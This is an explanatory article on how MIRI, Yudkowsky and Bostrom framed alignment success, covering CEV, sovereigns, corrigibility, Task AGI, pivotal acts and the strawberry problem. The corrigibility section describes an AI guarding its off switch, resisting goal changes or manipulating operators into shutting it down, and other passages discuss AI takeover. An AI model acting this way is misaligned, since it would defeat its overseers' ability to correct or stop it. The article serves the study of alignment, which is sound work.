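# Survival as the measure of success in pessimistic writing on AI alignment

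## Background: what MIRI and Nick Bostrom wanted from superintelligence in 2014

Alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue what its makers intend. Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has treated it as a matter of life and death. They expect people to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and then superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans in practically every field. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control of the world from humans or kill everyone. The most pessimistic of these researchers have greatly changed their views on how good the result of building a superintelligence must be to count as a success.

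In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the pessimists, wrote that alignment would count as solved if there were any survivors at all. Under such a survival-level criterion, an AI succeeds if it does not kill (or, in some versions, disempower) everyone. But in 2014 researchers at MIRI, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, had a much more demanding aim. They wanted superintelligence to benefit humanity, and they were working on how to give a machine goals that would bring this about.

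The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, formerly called the Singularity Institute. Nate Soares joined it as a researcher in 2014 and later became its president. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked elsewhere, as director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. But he gave several pages of his 2014 book to a proposal by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and MIRI researchers cited the book throughout their own plans.

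### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction is the simplest outcome these writers feared. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the example of an AI that learns the goal of making humans smile. A powerful enough system could satisfy that goal by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, leaving no people alive.

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes early extinction but also the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a good future, so such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. The definition appears in *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future. Yudkowsky's example was the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots guard people from death and pain without regard for their liberty. Everyone in the story is alive,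 but Yudkowsky judged that "the future of humankind is lost".

Disempowerment means that people no longer decide what happens to them. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared humanity's prospects with those of the gorillas, whose fate "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves". The people in *With Folded Hands* are disempowered too, so the categories overlap, but only partly, because a ruler might be kind. In 2004, Yudkowsky disliked the thought of turning humanity's destiny over to "an external god, even a humane external god", but he added in brackets, "better that than being dead". So he already ranked death at the bottom, benign loss of control above it, and a humanity in charge of its own future, which was his aim, at the top.

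### Coherent extrapolated volition

A programmer who could install any goal in a superintelligence would still have to choose one. Yudkowsky expected most people in that position to write down a short list of moral principles. The list would leave out most of what humans care about, and a mistake in any item could not be undone. He proposed instead that the AI work out what humankind would want if it were better informed and wiser, and then do that. He called this target coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

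He started from the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must pick one of two boxes. Fred decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A because he asked for it would not help him. In this example, the real Fred and the better-informed Fred differ by only one fact. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer asked what the code of a superintelligence should look like, he would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he would have dropped many of his present beliefs.

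The full definition applies the same operation to everyone. The AI begins with people as they are and models what they would wish if they "knew more", as in the diamond example, "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extended to include thinking better, and "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but really he just hates him, and he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI models Fred as the person he hopes to become, who no longer wants to kill Steve. The people in the model also grow up "farther together", because company and argument change what people want, and a mind extrapolated in isolation would be a poor guide.

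The AI should act only where the extrapolation converges, so that it can tell what people would want, and where their wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Under the remaining conditions, people's wishes about which of their wishes should count also shape the answer. Bostrom illustrated this with an alcoholic who wants a drink and also wants not to want it.

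Bostrom answered the objection that human moralities differ too much to blend by saying that CEV does not blend them. People with different favourite dishes can agree that food should not be poisonous, and the AI could prevent poisoning while leaving the cooking to them. He thought even enemies might accept CEV. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist would each expect a wiser humanity to come to share his or her view, while neither would be happy with a compromise. He was less sure about whose wishes should count. If only living adult humans count at the start, they might together block protection for animals or digital minds, and he conceded that the outcome could be "morally rotten".

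Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, which he called an "initial dynamic". It would find out what humanity would like in its place and hand over to that. The successor might be another AI, a world government, or a few background rules that work like laws of nature. If humanity would rather have no such machine, the AI would shut itself down. The builders therefore had to make an AI good enough to work out what humanity would want, but did not have to describe the ideal society themselves.

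He openly acknowledged that the plan was unfinished. In one passage he proposed making it easier for humanity's extrapolated wishes to forbid something than to command it. Two days later he decided that such rules probably belonged to a later stage, and he published both views. He also wanted the plan to fail safely. If the AI found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted future and answer yes or no. But he doubted that anyone could do that job well, since a good future would contain things that shock a person of today, much as the America of 2000 would have shocked an American of 1800.

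In 2004, Yudkowsky listed three tasks: keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and finding a kind of goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He called the last "the hard part", so the view that most of the difficulty lies in survival goes back at least that far. He thought careless builders were unlikely to succeed well enough to create a comfortable prison like the one in the story, and wrote, "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya." Unlike in the later statements, he still insisted on the easier task of choosing a good purpose. He wrote that a project that solved the technical problems but gave its AI a bad purpose would have failed as surely as one that failed at the first step.

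### The sovereign

CEV addresses what an AI should aim at, but not how much freedom it has to act. Bostrom named types of AI that differ in this freedom. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, perhaps very long-range objectives without waiting for instructions. *Superintelligence 15*, a December 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sorts these types partly by how much continuing say humans have in what the AI does. By that measure, even an AI that did an office job on its own initiative would be a sovereign. The relevant kind here is a superintelligent sovereign, which would act on its goal for the whole future.

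Bostrom thought that being able to tell a genie to stop made it little safer than a sovereign. A stop order would work on a genie that had misunderstood a command in some harmless way, but a genie whose final goal had become carrying out the command would ignore the order. A genie clever enough to grasp what its owner really meant could also predict the owner's next command, so it would differ little from a sovereign.

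Bostrom still saw reasons to rank oracles as safest and sovereigns as least safe. Operators can lock an oracle in a sealed system and try to limit a genie's ambitions, but neither precaution suits a sovereign. However, the ranking ignores the risk that operators will abuse the enormous power an oracle or a genie gives them. A sovereign could serve no one in particular and resist later attempts to corrupt it. He compared creating such a sovereign to choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it, and thought it might make agreement between rivals easier.

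The most ambitious design in this literature combines the two ideas in a sovereign that carries out humanity's CEV. Bostrom used it as his example when he asked whether people should inspect an AI's plans beforehand. Builders would first make an oracle and have it forecast what the sovereign would do, with pictures of the future, statistics on well-being and the life stories of a few typical inhabitants. A reviewer could veto the launch, but only a few times before the project ended. The inspection would come before the launch because the sovereign would need nobody's approval afterwards, so an error in its goal could be permanent. Between 2015 and 2017, Yudkowsky advised against this design for the first AI and put it off to a later stage.

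### MIRI's research agenda of December 2014

MIRI's own plans from this period were more technical. On 23 December 2014 it released a research agenda by Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The stated aim was for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people to have "a positive impact on humanity" (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). Soares and Fallenstein called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", so a machine that did no harm and no good would not qualify. Looking aligned in tests was not enough either. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, described a solid theoretical understanding of why one may trust the system as "necessary", which a later revision of the paper changed to "important".

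They left open which goals are beneficial. In a footnote, they allowed that the AI might learn the preferences of its operators, of all humans or of all sapient creatures. They mentioned Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could reason about what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think, which is close to CEV on a smaller scale. But they considered this largely a matter for philosophy, outside the technical work they could start on. The agenda could thus lead to CEV but did not require it.

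The agenda had three parts, and most of it went to the first, highly reliable agent designs. The purpose was an AI that would pursue whatever goal it had, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein told the story of a search program with the task of designing an oscillator. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed the trick. A superintelligence could find far stranger ones, so they wanted theory as well as testing, and they saw four gaps in the theory:

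- How should an agent model a world of which it is itself a part? The standard mathematics put the agent outside its environment.
- What makes a decision good? Let an agent play the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate) against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning recommends betrayal, because it holds the copy's move fixed, although the copy is bound to make the same move.
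- How should an agent reason about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to work out? One may know every part of a complicated machine and still be unable to say where the ball will come out.
- How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? It cannot check all the successor's moves in advance, for if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent.

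The last of these mattered because they thought the first AGI might itself create the superintelligence, in which case the outcome would depend on the first system's judgement. They did not expect theory to yield a working machine directly, and compared its role to that of exhaustive search in chess. No program can search every possible line of play, but programmers who understand the idea of such a search know what their shortcuts are approximating.

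The second part was error tolerance. Programmers will make mistakes in the first version of any AI, so the AI must let them correct those mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein called the reasoning they wanted corrigible, and corrigibility has since become the usual word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI won't be corrigible by default. If an agent's goal is to bring about as much of some result as possible, it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because less of the result would then come about. Yudkowsky recalled in 2004 that he had run into this problem early on. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function", and he had set out to find a correctable function that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. Ten years later, *Corrigibility*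 was the first of six papers listed as supporting the agenda.

The shutdown problem, a toy version, shows why it is hard. An agent that expects 10 units of utility from finishing its task and none from being shut down will guard its off switch. If shutdown is worth 20 units instead, the agent will press the switch itself or trick someone else into pressing it. It has no reason to interfere only if the two values are exactly equal, and they must stay equal in every situation it meets. Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference aims to keep them equal, and Soares and Fallenstein judged it a partial solution. They had less hope for penalising deception, because an agent that still had an incentive to resist would look for manipulations that the definition of deception didn't cover. They also considered giving the AI a preference for having little impact on the world, but found "little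 impact" just as hard to define, since the AI cannot avoid physically changing even its computer's memory.

A first attempt at a corrigible AI doesn't have to be as accurate as a first attempt at CEV, because people can still repair a corrigible AI whose goals are somewhat wrong. The stated purpose of corrigibility, that human errors "do not lead to catastrophe", is close to making survival the goal. In the agenda, though, corrigibility was a safety measure on the way to a beneficial system, and Soares and Fallenstein went straight on to warn that a "highly-reliable, error-tolerant agent design does not guarantee positive impact".

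The third part, value learning, was meant to give the superintelligence the right goals, which it would otherwise lack. A superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources, spread laboratories over the living world and kidnap people as test subjects. Its makers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as "bad" depends on a great deal of unspoken human knowledge. Intelligence alone would not make the machine do what they meant, because it could understand their intent and not care, just as humans understand what evolution "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives.

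Since nobody can write out human intentions in code, the machine would have to learn them from examples, which can mislead it. If it were shown many happy people labeled "good", the simplest conclusion it could draw is that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and it might then build smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted systems that detect what their examples leave undecided and ask the operators about it.

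In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein gave priority to what was needed for a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system", because early smarter-than-human systems could take over some of the research if people could trust them. They sought the least that humans must understand before beginning to delegate, rather than trying to solve everything first. They still wanted the eventual result to be beneficial.

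### Good enough outcomes and the maxipok rule

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he was looking for ways to reach a "survivable and beneficial outcome", and the book puts considerable emphasis on "beneficial". He proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". One practical form was a windfall clause, in which a firm would promise that any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to everyone. The last pages name two priorities together, reducing existential risk and finding a path towards "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment", the endowment being the resources of the universe that our descendants could reach. The book hardly describes what life on that path would be like. Bostrom (2024)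 made that his subject a decade later in *Deep Utopia*.

Despite these high hopes, Bostrom advised builders to reduce the risk of a catastrophic error before trying to get every detail right, for two reasons. First, the cosmic endowment is so large that humanity could waste part of it and still have plenty. Second, a superintelligence with sound foundations might repair its own remaining faults, so that many different starting points would lead to the same good end. Even if they led to different ends, many of those might still be "good enough to count as existential success".

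This tolerance follows a rule of thumb that Bostrom had proposed before the book, for people acting out of impersonal concern for the good of all. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". The reasoning goes back to his essay *Astronomical Waste*. As Forethought summarise it, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and is neutral about risk. The future could hold vastly more lives than the present, so even a small change in the chance of losing it outweighs almost any improvement to its details.

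Maxipok is a lower bar than CEV, since an OK outcome may be wasteful, untidy and far from what a wiser humanity would have picked. It is higher than survival because of the second half of the definition of existential catastrophe. The robots of *With Folded Hands* pass a survival test and fail this one. So would a world in which a few thousand people lived on with no prospect of ever recovering. In symbols:

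P(OK outcome) = P(survival) × P(no permanent, drastic loss of potential, given survival)

A survival-level criterion uses only the first factor, the chance that humanity survives. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 60% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of keeping its potential. The chance of an OK outcome is then 54%. A second plan raises the chance of survival to 80%, but through measures so crushing that humanity keeps its potential in only half of the cases where it survives, so the chance of an OK outcome is 40%. Someone who considers only survival prefers the second plan, while someone who follows maxipok prefers the first. The two rules agree if survival almost always leads to a good future, or if the second factor is about the same for every available plan.

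Some philosophers think even maxipok is too modest a goal. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, object that it assumes futures fall into two clusters, with little in between. If the values that people build into AI, or the first global institutions, can make the whole future permanently somewhat better or worse, then avoiding catastrophe is only part of the task. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but entrench authoritarian rule and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. The expected value of the future would be 99% of what it could be without this government and 95% with it, yet someone who cared only about existential risk would choose the government. The example depends on the loss being small, because authoritarian rule that permanently destroyed most of the future's value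 would itself count as an existential catastrophe under maxipok.

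## 2015 to 2017: a limited AI that stops others from causing disaster

In the plans of 2004 and 2014, a single superintelligence might have been in charge of the whole future. Between 2015 and 2017, Yudkowsky and MIRI came to favour building two AIs in sequence. The first would do only enough to stop other people from building an AI that destroys the world. The second could be built later, when nobody was in a hurry, and might then take on the long-run future. Yudkowsky worked out most of this on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and MIRI published its own version in December 2017.

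### The minimality principle

Yudkowsky assumed that each small increase in an AI's power brings a small increase in danger, and that whoever built the first AGI would have competitors close behind. He concluded that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from "destroying the world six months later". Arbital's *Minimality principle* also calls this rule the "Principle of Least Everything".

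On this view, the danger of a plan depends on the thinking it requires from the AI, and a plan with few risky-looking physical steps may require very dangerous thinking. Suppose one plan has the AI build molecular machines, while another has it win over the world's governments by argument. The first might be safer, even though the second looks gentler, because winning over governments would require a detailed understanding of human minds, which the AI could also use to manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky used the term "behaviorist genie" for an AI that would know a great deal about matter, perhaps enough to invent nanotechnology, but would model human minds crudely or not at all.

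The same restraint applies to how the AI searches for strategies. Searching every possible field for ways to reach a goal is risky, but the AI may sometimes have to do it. Designers could let it search within a single field for routine work and make wider searches rare and visible. The AI would need permission for each wide search, and its operators would check the results before it continued.

### The Task AGI

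A Task AGI fits this rule. It follows a series of orders from people, each limited in scope, which makes it a kind of genie in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom had doubted that genies were much safer than sovereigns, but Yudkowsky's version relies on limits in the goal as well as on orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task as a goal that the AI can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Putting in more effort must not keep producing results that the AI values more highly.

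Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gave the example of an AI ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI might fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case some of it turned out to be a car, or paint the cars white and light them to look pink because white paint is cheaper. A safe Task AGI would do none of this, would not run over people standing in the way, and would ask before developing any new technology for the job. It would also have an abort button that stopped any machines it had already released, since switching off the AI alone would leave them running.

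He broke the problem into smaller ones that researchers could start on:

- A low-impact AI avoids large effects of every kind, or asks about them first. The hope is that "big impact" is easier to define than "bad impact", which depends on everything people care about. However, an AI that took the instruction too literally might freeze the world in place, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.
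- A mildly optimising AI paints the car, sees that the job is done well enough and stops. It is not sufficient to build an AI that accepts any good-enough result, because such an AI might also accept a plan to rewrite itself as an all-out maximiser.
- A conservative AI keeps close to its examples. After seeing twenty burritos, it makes a twenty-first very like them, and nobody has to remember to warn it against poisonous ones.

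Soares and Fallenstein had mentioned low impact in 2014 as one of several possible safety measures, but it was nearly central to the design of a Task AGI.

Yudkowsky gave four reasons why such a machine might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its builders can limit its power to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its work is limited in space and time. Its builders have to describe only how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than everything that matters to people. He thought these advantages together would move the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and some researchers doubt even that.

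The drawback is what he called moral hazard. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while developing it, when they may not yet have much power over anyone else, whereas the users of a Task AGI face it for as long as they can give the system orders. He also worried that researchers who began with limited systems would dismiss problems too early, and advised them to think through the sovereign first and then check which of its problems were easier to solve for a limited system.

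Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured training AI to predict what people would approve of, objected that the AI would soon fall hopelessly behind less scrupulous rivals if people had to make every medium- and long-term decision themselves. He described a "pseudo-genie" that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have answered. He argued that it should be about as safe as the real genie unless it predicted badly. Yudkowsky (2015) replied on 31 December that this seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, a person answering the hundredth question might behave differently if the AI had only predicted their answers to the previous ninety-nine, without ever asking them.

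Christiano's point about rivals matters because the plan can work with a slow, cautious Task AGI only if its builders are well ahead of everyone else. MIRI later made such a lead one of its conditions for success.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky needed a name for tasks that, unlike painting cars pink, would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI the following year. Here, a pivotal act means a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". That definition reflects usage as of late 2021. Before then, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes on the same scale.

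In his main example, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as computer programs at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each of them about 27 years of thinking time in a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the act would not save the world by itself. But they would have time to check their work, whereas otherwise they would be racing everybody else at the same speed. His other candidates include raising human intelligence well above its present maximum, which need not involve AI, and directly preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage.

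Curing cancer would not be pivotal, and neither would making a billion dollars on the stock market. Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up, no matter how many harmless cards come first. A card that changed the aces left in the pack from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, because the game would go on as before.

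He defined the term this strictly because he expected people to stretch it. Someone who wants a grant for AI safety may prefer a problem they know they can finish, such as a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment. They can then argue that unemployment slows the economy, that poorer countries are more hostile to one another, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link might hold, but the paper would be only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome.

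To count as a success, an AI must be both safe and powerful enough to perform a pivotal act. Anyone can make a perfectly safe "AI" that is no use for a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky's examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Meeting both conditions is difficult because most acts that would change the situation seem to require very general intelligence. Yudkowsky saw the central question for limited AI as how to find a pivotal act such that an AI able to do that, and not certain other things, would be much safer to build.

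### CEV as a target for a second AI

Yudkowsky still proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but for a later AI. Under CEV, an AI would do what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is a target that everyone in a project might accept for "their *second* AI", after a Task AGI.

One of his reasons was that CEV requires a sovereign, an AI that acts by itself on an open-ended mission, with all the dangers that involves. Another was that the goal is strange and refers back to itself. Even its plainest terms, such as "know more", seem to depend on human values. The builders might first need an AI that understands what people mean by their instructions, so that they could then explain CEV to it. But nobody can write out in code how to understand people either, so that AI would itself depend on a system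 for learning goals. He thought it unlikely that anyone would get all these layers right on the first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine.

He allowed that CEV might work as a first target if it proved simpler than it looked and if AGI was far enough off for people to do a great deal of safety work first. If AGI was twenty years away or less, he thought a Task AGI with a fairly simple pivotal act would be wiser.

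In the meantime, CEV could help people cooperate. Alice, Bob and Carol may disagree about what a good future is, but they can agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a later AI, and set up checks to hold the two to it. Agreement is easier before anyone knows what the AI would conclude. The page presents CEV as an answer to what people will try next once they have "gotten out from under the shadow of immediate doom".

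In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that implementing CEV probably wasn't a good move for "baseline humans" even if they had a long time to deliberate. By then he seems to have thought that people would have to become more intelligent before trying to build the second machine.

### The eight steps of December 2017

MIRI (2017) set out its view of the whole problem in a fundraising post, under the heading "Strategic background". It began with the result it wanted and asked what would most likely have to happen just before that, then repeated the question until it reached something people could do at once. The chain therefore runs backwards in time:

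1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can and brings it about, with good outcomes for all sentient beings.
2. To do that, people need a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and judgement. They might use it to solve the full alignment problem for AGI that acts on its own.
3. A stable period can start only after the acute risk period has ended. This is the time during which someone could build a world-destroying AI and nothing yet prevents it.
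4. To end it, people need some technology that removes the risk. MIRI thought that several future technologies might serve, but did not list them.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is with task-directed AGI, which would automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. Someone must therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI", with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
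7. If someone succeeds, MIRI would expect two causes. A well-run project had a technological lead (7a), and its developers understood what problem each part of their system was working on (7b).
8. For developers to understand their system that well, leading researchers must steer early towards designs that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other designs would take years to align afterwards, if it was possible at all.

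Step 5 uses the Task AGI described in the Arbital pages. Steps 3 and 4 correspond to the pivotal act, although the post does not use that term.

According to MIRI, the project in step 7a would need strong security, the ability to keep research secret, trustworthy leadership, ample resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. The developers in step 7b would also need to be able to state and check every assumption behind their claim that the system was safe, and would have to refuse any change that made the system harder to understand.

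The chain was MIRI's answer to what the most plausible explanation would be if things went well, not a forecast that they would. MIRI added in a footnote that other, less likely routes also deserved some effort. At least two readers mistook the chain for a list of things MIRI intended to do, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. MIRI was working only on step 8, trying to clear up confusions about how reasoning works in the hope that this would make other people's designs easier to align.

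### Minimal capability and full alignment

At least two other people had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was advising developers to do as little alignment work as they could get away with before switching the system on, or to keep the system weak instead of making it safe.

"Minimal" referred to capability. Bensinger explained that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and "also build the system to have the bare minimum of capabilities". Every extra ability is one more thing to align and one more thing that can go wrong. Keeping the system weak helps a lot when the foundations are good, but it cannot replace them. A good plan should still work, or at least fail safely, if the AI turns out much more intelligent than its makers intended.

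One reader asked whether developers who had worked hard on safety, but knew of a remaining flaw that would appear above a certain level of intelligence, could run the system well below that level. According to one reply, a project leaning heavily on this for its first AGI was "probably in a really bad state". A system that looked for solutions to problems its makers did not want solved, and failed for lack of computing power, would become dangerous as soon as it had more. A system that didn't look for such solutions at all would be more promising.

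On the correct reading, MIRI had relaxed its requirements in only one respect. The first AI no longer had to know what a good future was or be able to create one. People still had to be just as sure that it would do what they intended, and it had to be extremely reliable within its limits. MIRI was not yet saying, as Yudkowsky would in 2022, that any outcome with survivors would count as success.

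### What MIRI postponed and what it kept

The good long-run future is step 1, so it was still the goal, but MIRI postponed defining it and building a machine to pursue it. One reason was technical difficulty. Another was that people who rushed to lock in one idea of the best possible future would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing it and in carrying it out. This second reason would hold even if aligning a sovereign were no harder than aligning a Task AGI.

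CEV relied on the AI to work out what a good future would be. In the 2017 chain, people would do more of that thinking, using the stable period to improve their judgement before making any irreversible decision. The fifty fast-running researchers would be in much the same position.

In a 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Bensinger related the chain to CEV. He expected that if the future goes well, humanity will eventually build an AGI that does "something vaguely CEV-like", probably during step 2. But he thought humanity first has to get through steps 3 to 6 with a limited task AGI. There would be plenty of time for steps 1 and 2 afterwards, so he thought almost all of the field's attention should go to the other steps. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed his comment.

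Bensinger thought the larger goal still affected who should build the first AI. One of MIRI's conditions for the project in step 7a was "a commitment to the common good". In a comment under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, he explained that the project should care about both the immediate welfare of people on Earth and achieving "transhumanist astronomical goods", and that it should have enough moral humility not to act on every idea that sounded good to it. A project that kept everyone alive but used its AGI to rule them permanently would have carried out something like steps 3 to 6 and made step 1 impossible.

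### When and why did the plan change?

MIRI had promised in the fundraising post to explain its strategic views further "in the near future". Issa Rice, who compiled a public timeline of MIRI's history, later asked what had happened to the explanation. Bensinger apologised for the delay. He said that some of the topics were sensitive and that the staff had repeatedly failed to word their thoughts in a way they felt comfortable publishing. He did not expect a long account in the next six months.

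Rice then raised a more basic complaint about the number of steps in MIRI's plan, which seemed to have grown from one (build a sovereign) to two (build a task-directed AGI first, then a sovereign), and perhaps now to three, with a minimal aligned AGI before the task-directed AGI. He asked why there should be three steps rather than two or four. He thought MIRI had never explained even the move from one to two, and credited the point to Wei Dai, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004.

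The third step was probably a misunderstanding. In the chain, task-directed AGI does the work of step 5, and minimal aligned AGI is what someone must build to do it, so the two terms seem to describe the same machine. "Task-directed" refers to the kind of goal it has and "minimal" to how much it can do. Bensinger's 2022 summary of steps 3 to 6 as the use of a "limited task AGI" fits this reading.

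The complaint about the first change is harder to answer. The Arbital pages give several arguments for building a Task AGI first, but they do not say what Yudkowsky or MIRI had believed before, or which argument or discovery changed their minds.

Judging by texts from the time, Yudkowsky's thinking had shifted towards a limited AI by the end of 2015, and MIRI's interest had followed by early 2016 at the latest. In *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky observed that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI by itself and described MIRI's mission as "just go do it", but he did not say what kind of AI he had in mind. The research agenda of December 2014 left open the choice between a sovereign and a more limited AI. By 31 December 2015 Yudkowsky was defending genies against Christiano, and on 15 March 2016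 he wrote that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in work on Task AGI. He last edited the *Minimality principle* page on 19 October 2017, about six weeks before the fundraising post.

Few people outside MIRI noticed the idea of pivotal acts. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a later post on how people misuse the term, Arbital had an article on pivotal acts in 2015, but the post's author did not hear people discuss them until 2020.

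The argument revived when Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, attacked MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a world-altering friendly AI, which people later called a sovereign. Dai believed that MIRI had abandoned the plan mainly because of new evidence that alignment was technically hard, but that there had been good reasons against it from the start. He argued that a small team could not have found every hidden safety problem, and that it had no right to rely on its own controversial moral philosophy or to acquire that much power.

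People who had known MIRI at the time replied with differing memories. Eli Tyre believed there had been "an intentional switch, around 2016", though he wasn't confident of the date. He said MIRI's goal changed from building a sovereign pursuing CEV to building a corrigible AI with the minimum science and engineering ability needed to stabilise the world. A team, probably of uploaded people, would then solve the full problem. His account closely matches the documents, though his date may be a little late.

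Another commenter, who entered the field after reading Yudkowsky around 2011, remembered picturing "a minimal AGI that can shut down AI research" by about 2015. One comment in the thread describes the sovereign as mainly a test case for thought experiments, and its writer says they never learned when Yudkowsky had changed his mind. If many people around MIRI thought this way, their emphasis may have shifted gradually, even if Yudkowsky changed his deliberately.

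Others disagreed about whether MIRI had meant to build anything itself. The commenter Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a different plan, which was to make technical progress, create a field of research and improve the thinking of the people who would make the decisions. He thought planning to take over the world was enormously different from advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it for a pivotal act. The commenter jessicata recalled discussions inside MIRI about what such an act might be. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger than that. She thought it was unclear how large a part MIRI expected to play.

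Dai guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to help build a world-altering AI himself and also the most influential. That would explain why the memories differ, and perhaps why MIRI never published an agreed account of the change.

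## The strawberry problem: is a limited task easier to align than human values?

In its 2017 plan, MIRI assumed that people could align a Task AGI, which would carry out a limited job and stop, much sooner than an AI that pursued coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky used a task about strawberries to show how hard it would be to align even a Task AGI, and in 2022 researchers argued over whether he was right that the Task AGI would be easier.

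### Two identical strawberries

In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked how programmers could tell an AI that they wanted a strawberry and not a plastic imitation. He deliberately left out other dangers, such as the AI mugging someone for the fruit. He included them in a later version of the problem, which he described to the podcaster Sam Harris in a conversation MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He said that almost all the difficulty of alignment is already present in the task of getting an AI to make two strawberries "identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level" and put them on a plate without destroying the universe.

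In later versions the AI must also do nothing else afterwards. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), explained what each part of the task is for:

- Copying a strawberry cell by cell tests capability. Nobody knows how to do it, though it is clearly physically possible, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology.
- Making strawberries, and not something else, shows that the operators can direct the AI towards a goal they chose.
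- Doing nothing else shows restraint. The AI is either corrigible or very well aligned to "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction".

If the strawberries did not have to be identical, a robot arm could do the task with ordinary fruit. Elsewhere, Soares dropped the demand for restraint and considered an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. He thought this problem was easier, because "diamond" is a simpler concept than "strawberry" and the AI need not be corrigible. Such an AI would kill its makers even though they had directed it perfectly.

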